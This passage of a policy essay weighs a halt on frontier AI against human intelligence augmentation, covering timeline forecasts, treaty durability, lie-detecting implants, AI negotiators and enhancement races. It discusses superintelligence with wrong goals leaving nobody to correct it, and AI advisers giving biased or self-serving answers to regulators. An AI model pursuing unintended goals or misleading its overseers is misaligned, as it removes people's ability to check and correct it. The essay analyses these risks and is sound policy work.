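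Chatham House also blames a decline in trust and shared values, but this explanation fits the events less well. The American and Chinese governments agreed on a warning channel even though they have different political systems and use different names for the technology. Large majorities of Americans who distrust many of their institutions still favour AI safety rules. Disagreement about facts probably matters more for inspections, since two governments that interpret the same test differently could accuse each other of cheating.

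The September agreement on an incident channel is consistent with Chatham House's view that binding coordination is close to impossible, because Chatham House's researchers allowed for limited cooperation on narrow subjects. An agreement that made both countries give up something valuable, such as a training run that either could otherwise have completed, would be evidence against their view.

Their prediction that a crisis could break the deadlock is also hard to test. Less than three months after the Hugging Face attack, the leading companies had paused some of their work, matched each other's promises on evaluators and signed the accord, and the United States and China had announced their channel. The attack probably contributed, but officials and companies also had other reasons to act. Governments had adopted no treaties on AI nearly five months after the attack, whereas they adopted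 two treaties within five months of Chernobyl.

But the attack didn't kill anyone or spread radiation across Europe, so it may have been too small to have that effect. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, expects deadly military AI mistakes to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He told VOA that governments should work out beforehand how such mistakes could start or escalate a war. They could do that without first agreeing to slow down.

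## How each claim depends on the other

If governments agreed to stop building more capable AI, they would still have to decide how to use the time gained. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to use some of it to make people smarter. They doubt that existing researchers can solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what people intend, but think that smarter researchers might.

### Halting AI to give people time

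Yudkowsky used to have a different plan. At the start of his career, he considered both AI and human augmentation and chose AI, mainly because he didn't expect augmentation to take anyone beyond the existing human range in time to matter (Yudkowsky, 2008). Leaving the problem of safe AI to future augmented people seemed reckless to him, since AI might come first. He also thought that halting a technology tends to require everyone's consent, and that plans requiring everyone's consent don't work.

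His current plan begins with a halt, which looks a little more achievable than it did in 2008 because few companies can afford to train frontier models. But he and Soares argue for it mainly on the grounds that carrying on would kill everyone, which doesn't make an agreement easier to reach.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?* (from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who often felt sure they were close to making gold and couldn't tell they were wrong. In most sciences, experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares also oppose having AI solve alignment, because an AI able to do so would already be dangerous and people couldn't check its answer.

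Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and advocates of human augmentation hope that people somewhat smarter than he was could solve AI alignment in the same way. Such people might notice when they were fooling themselves. They would also have ordinary human emotions and motives, so nobody would have to align them first.

The claim about self-deception has the least support. Isaac Newton, one of the cleverest people in history, spent decades on alchemy. The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak concluded in 2013 that intelligence has little to do with how strongly people favour evidence for their own side. Nobody has studied people much smarter than Einstein, so the pattern might not hold for them, but there is no particular reason to expect it to change. Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan very uncertain and want humanity to explore other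 approaches too.

They insist that the halt has to come first, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that at the present rate of work, dangerous AI is K years away and a way to make it safe is S years away. Smarter people speed up AI research by a factor of a and safety research by a factor of b. Safety then comes first only if

b/a > S/K.

If safety research needs 20 years (S) and dangerous AI is 5 years away (K), augmentation has to speed up safety research more than four times as much as AI research for the solution to arrive first. If it doubles the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in two and a half years and the solution in ten. A halt to AI research removes the deadline, so doubling the speed of safety research cuts the wait for a solution from 20 years to 10.

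Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement of this kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans dangerous AI research. People would keep the safe AI applications they already have. Because the parties don't trust each other, verification is a key part of the proposal.

A long halt would need the limits on research as well as those on training. Otherwise, better methods would keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous system needs, and the cap on training would gradually stop working.

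Limits on research could in turn hinder augmentation. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* (Bain, McCay and Singh, 2026) discusses the idea that better brain devices will produce data for better models of the brain, which AI researchers could then use. A halt would therefore need rules about which brain research to allow. Embryo selection avoids most of this problem, because a genetic score can predict a trait without anyone knowing how the brain produces it, but this method is very slow.

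People who think rivals will never jointly hold back from AI have to reject the plan, however well augmentation might work. The case for a halt depends much less on augmentation. Yudkowsky and Soares say people who dislike human enhancement can still join them in demanding a halt.

### How long the halt would have to last

A child selected as an embryo in 2026 would be born in 2027 and turn 25 in 2052, which is an early age to start leading research. The table compares 2052 with forecasts of when AI will reach two milestones. The last column allows ten years after that for the child to do the research.

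| Forecast | Median date | Delay until the child is 25 | Delay with ten years of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, Daniel Kokotajlo | mid-2028 | about 24 years | about 34 years |
| Automated coder, Eli Lifland | mid-2030 | about 22 years | about 32 years |
| AGI, superforecasters | 2047 | 5 years | 15 years |
| AGI, experts | 2050 | 2 years | 12 years |

The first two forecasts are from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). There, AI counts as an automated coder when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The other two forecasts are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction. AGI here means AI that outperforms 90% of professionals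 in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much more demanding standard than replacing programmers.

The definitions explain only part of the roughly 20-year gap. Brendan Halstead, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, doubts that AI would take more than five years to get from automated coding to matching top experts at nearly everything, if AI also speeds up hardware development. The two groups disagree mostly about how fast AI is advancing. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

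Its dates also apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts thought was 80% likely. Including the other 20% moves the overall median to roughly the 62nd percentile of the conditional forecast, which is later than 2050. By that estimate, the child might reach 25 before AGI even without any delay.

Kokotajlo's group revised its forecasts in August. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they became slightly shorter, and three ways of predicting the automated coder gave similar dates. One method uses time horizons, one uses AI companies' revenue, and the third uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait would then be

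5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months,

which ends in May 2028.

The estimate of present uplift is the easiest to dispute. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put it at 4, but people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. METR's trial put it between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 1.04 moves it to spring 2030, when the child would be a toddler. Halstead, who is more cautious, still gives an 80% chance that the automated coder arrives by January 2035. Even if it arrived that late, the halt would have to last 17 years.

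Lifland and colleagues also clarified that their dates assume AI advances as fast as technically feasible. Because the dates don't already include a halt, they are a suitable baseline for estimating the effect of one. The AI Futures Project, which publishes the forecasts, had listed no newer update by 24 November.

The same group's plan would give the child much less time. In *AI 2040* (2026), Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues describe how American and Chinese action could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, when a child born in 2027 would be 13. They recommend this delay but don't predict it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would scale up slowly, extending a transition that might otherwise take a year to perhaps a decade.

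A longer agreement has more chances to fail. An agreement with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has a 62% chance of lasting 24 years. If the yearly chance is 5%, that falls to 29%. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has lasted more than 50 years, so a 24-year agreement is possible, but New START lasted only 15. If a halt collapsed in its twentieth year, the augmented generation would still be at university, and companies might restart the race with better chips.

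Embryo selection as clinics now offer it also wouldn't produce anyone smarter than Einstein, since it adds only a few IQ points on average. Repeated selection in the laboratory might add far more, but nobody has had a child that way. If the first such child were born in 2037, the halt would have to last until 2062 for that child to turn 25.

A method that worked on adults would greatly shorten the wait, but none has produced gains of that size. One reader of *We have to Upgrade*, who had studied neuroscience to work on enhancement, thought humanity needed about 20 years of delay. He thought extending the delay was easier than speeding up enhancement, and went to work on AI safety.

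### Whether smarter people would cooperate

If augmentation made people better at cooperating, it could help create or maintain the halt it needs. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who works on augmentation, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (written as tsvibt) that greater human intelligence would lower the risk from AI. He says he wrote it partly to invite counterarguments.

One of his arguments is a "reversal test". He argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it probably helps. He admits this isn't a proof. His first premise is also doubtful, because a less intelligent humanity would presumably take longer to build dangerous AI.

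His argument about motives is better. Many people want AGI because they hope it will cure diseases and make everyone richer. If millions of very able humans were already doing this, there would be less reason to risk building AGI, and less public support for it. Richer and more capable governments might also be better at monitoring AI research and negotiating treaties.

He also argues that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Extra intelligence should therefore help people trying to make AI safe more than people trying to make it powerful, so b would be larger than a in the formula above. But if safety is much harder than capability, S is also much larger than K, and b may have to be several times a for safety to come first.

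One objection to augmentation is that many of the smarter people would go to work at AI companies. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this would increase the risk. He replies that something must already be wrong with a society that directs so many able people into dangerous work, and that fixing the problem may take more intelligence. That could be true in the long run, but the new researchers might build dangerous AI before anyone had fixed society.

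He also suggests that smarter leaders of AI companies would see the danger more clearly, and that other researchers would find it harder to ignore warnings from people obviously cleverer than them. Some of this could happen, but in 2023 the heads of leading companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI and kept developing it. A smarter developer might estimate the danger more accurately and still race because it distrusts its rivals.

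Laboratory games give Benson-Tilsen some support. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) grouped people by their scores on an intelligence test and had them play repeated games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate much more. The difference was large when cheating brought a quick gain but a later loss. Players who expect to win permanently with their next move have no later loss to consider, so the result may not carry over to a race for superintelligence.

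Timing is an even bigger problem. Children selected as embryos might help renew an agreement in the 2050s, but they can't negotiate the first one. Governments would have to rely on existing adults for that, and on whatever tools those adults can use.

### Implants and AI as aids to agreement

Shulman suggested in 2023 that brain interfaces might let the leaders of the United States and China verify each other's honesty about an AGI treaty. If it worked, this would help with the hardest part of the assurance game, which is knowing whether the other side intends to hold back.

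No implant can do this. The speech devices tested so far decode the words a person is trying to say, but do not detect whether the person believes them. Brain scans have sometimes identified lies in experiments, but Giorgio Ganis and colleagues (2011) found that people could cut a scan's accuracy from 100% to 33% by secretly moving a finger or toe when certain items appeared. A head of government would have much more training and a much stronger reason to cheat than those participants.

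Even a perfect lie detector couldn't verify that a country was complying with a treaty. A president could sincerely promise to hold back without knowing about a secret project, and couldn't guarantee what successors would do during a 24-year halt, which would span six American presidential terms. Each side would also have to trust the company that built the detector. Inspecting data centres is less intrusive and would reveal more about what each country was doing.

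AI tools have the advantage of already existing. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built a system that reads the opinions of a group's members and drafts a statement they might all accept. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the human mediators were other participants, not professionals, and nobody had to give anything up by agreeing.

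Bargaining is closer to diplomacy. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues had people write instructions for AI agents, which held more than 100,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents tended to do better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Governments might use such agents to explore thousands of possible deals before their diplomats meet. But the agents only had to agree on terms, while the United States and China also have to worry about whether the other side will keep them.

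Governments would need to know whether an AI adviser favoured one side. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested several language models on questions about foreign policy crises. Some recommended escalation much more often than others, and the models often recommended less forceful action for Russia and China than for the United States and Britain. If each government used its own adviser, the two governments might get quite different accounts of the same crisis. If they shared one, both would want to inspect it, but the company that built it might refuse to let a rival country do so.

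AI is therefore the only augmentation likely to help with a first agreement, and the progress that would make it more helpful is the same progress the agreement would limit. A halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose would let negotiators keep the AI tools they had, but waiting for better tools would mean letting AI advance further before a halt.

### A race to enhance people

Augmentation could also create competition if it improves a person's chance of getting something in limited supply. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to imagine they were already having IVF and could choose, for free, an embryo with a 5% chance of attending one of the top 100 colleges instead of a 3% chance. About 38% said they would probably do it. But because those colleges have a limited number of places, if every family did this, the average chance would go back to about 3%, and any family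 that refused would fall behind.

People may then enhance their children mainly because others do. In an informal *Nature* poll reported by Brendan Maher in 2008, about a third of respondents said they would feel pressure to give their children cognitive drugs if other children at school were taking them. The respondents were readers who chose to answer, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the pressure is plausible. Governments could feel it too. If one country subsidised embryo selection to get better scientists, its rivals might do the same before anyone knew the long-term risks.

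Unlike college places, though, greater intelligence can benefit people who don't have it. A researcher who cures a disease helps everyone with that disease. Competition over augmentation would also probably move slowly, because each round of genetic enhancement takes a generation. That would give governments far more time to write rules than they have for AI.

Unequal access may be harder to fix. Testing 100 embryos for selection can cost up to $50,000, which most parents can't afford. Benson-Tilsen thinks augmentation has to be widely available to reduce the danger. If only a few people have it, they could use it to escape the majority's rules, or having it could tempt them to try when they otherwise wouldn't. This is close to Vinge's fear of a "sinister elite".

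The halt plan could easily begin with such an elite. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a team of genetically engineered geniuses guiding the world through the transition to superintelligence, and If Anyone Builds It admits that people could reasonably worry about a power grab. As safeguards, they propose starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution. But parents choosing an embryo can't tell whether it will become an altruistic adult, so the institution would have to select its researchers much later from a larger group of enhanced people. The people it rejected would be just as capable.

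Augmented people can also come to depend on whoever supplies their augmentation. In 2022 IEEE Spectrum reported that the company Second Sight had stopped supporting its retinal implants, which more than 350 people had received. AI companies can withdraw their products much faster. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice.

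This dependence is a greater danger to control of AI than the expense is. A regulator whose staff relied on an AI company's assistant might be unable to investigate that company if it withdrew the assistant. Even if the company left it in place, the assistant could be unreliable on questions about the company itself. Regulators could reduce the risk by using several suppliers or by running models on their own computers, though those models might be weaker than the ones they have to inspect.

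### Four combinations

Restraining AI affects whether people can keep pace with it. If a slowdown lengthens the time AI takes to double in capability from four months to a year, a tenfold gain in human productivity keeps a person ahead for 40 months instead of 13. People also get more time to learn how to check each system. Someone could therefore expect augmented people to fall behind unrestrained AI but keep pace with AI that governments had slowed.

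The table shows what each combination of the two claims would recommend.

| | Rivals fail to restrain AI | Rivals manage to restrain AI |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented people keep pace | Spread augmentation quickly and widely, and protect people's power to overrule AI | Let AI advance no faster than people can learn to check it |
| Augmented people fall behind | Try to make the first very powerful AI safe without later human correction, and prepare for emergencies | Halt or greatly slow AI until alignment is solved |

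Vinge's advice to amplify people because bans are futile fits the top left. The priority there is to stop a few companies or states from controlling the augmentation. They would also face continuing competitive pressure to remove the human from the team, even where the human still improved the result.

If people can keep pace with AI and rivals can hold back, a permanent halt would give up many benefits for little reason. Governments could instead set limits on speed, require human approval for dangerous actions, and relax the limits as people got better at supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach of audits, restricted permissions and gradual adoption would work best in this case, though they expect adoption to be slow even without an international agreement.

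Yudkowsky and Soares's current plan belongs in the bottom right because they say flatly in *If Anyone Builds It* that enhancement could not let humans keep pace with AI. In this case, augmentation is still useful as a way to solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence.

In 2008 Yudkowsky was closer to the bottom left, since he expected neither augmentation nor a halt to arrive in time. If that view was right, a short delay, better security and procedures for shutting down dangerous systems would still be worth having, but funding for embryo selection would come too late to help.

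The right combination can also change as AI improves. People might keep pace with the systems of 2026 and fall behind those of 2030. If governments waited until people had clearly fallen behind, they would have to negotiate a halt while understanding less about the systems they wanted to stop, and they might be taking advice from those systems.
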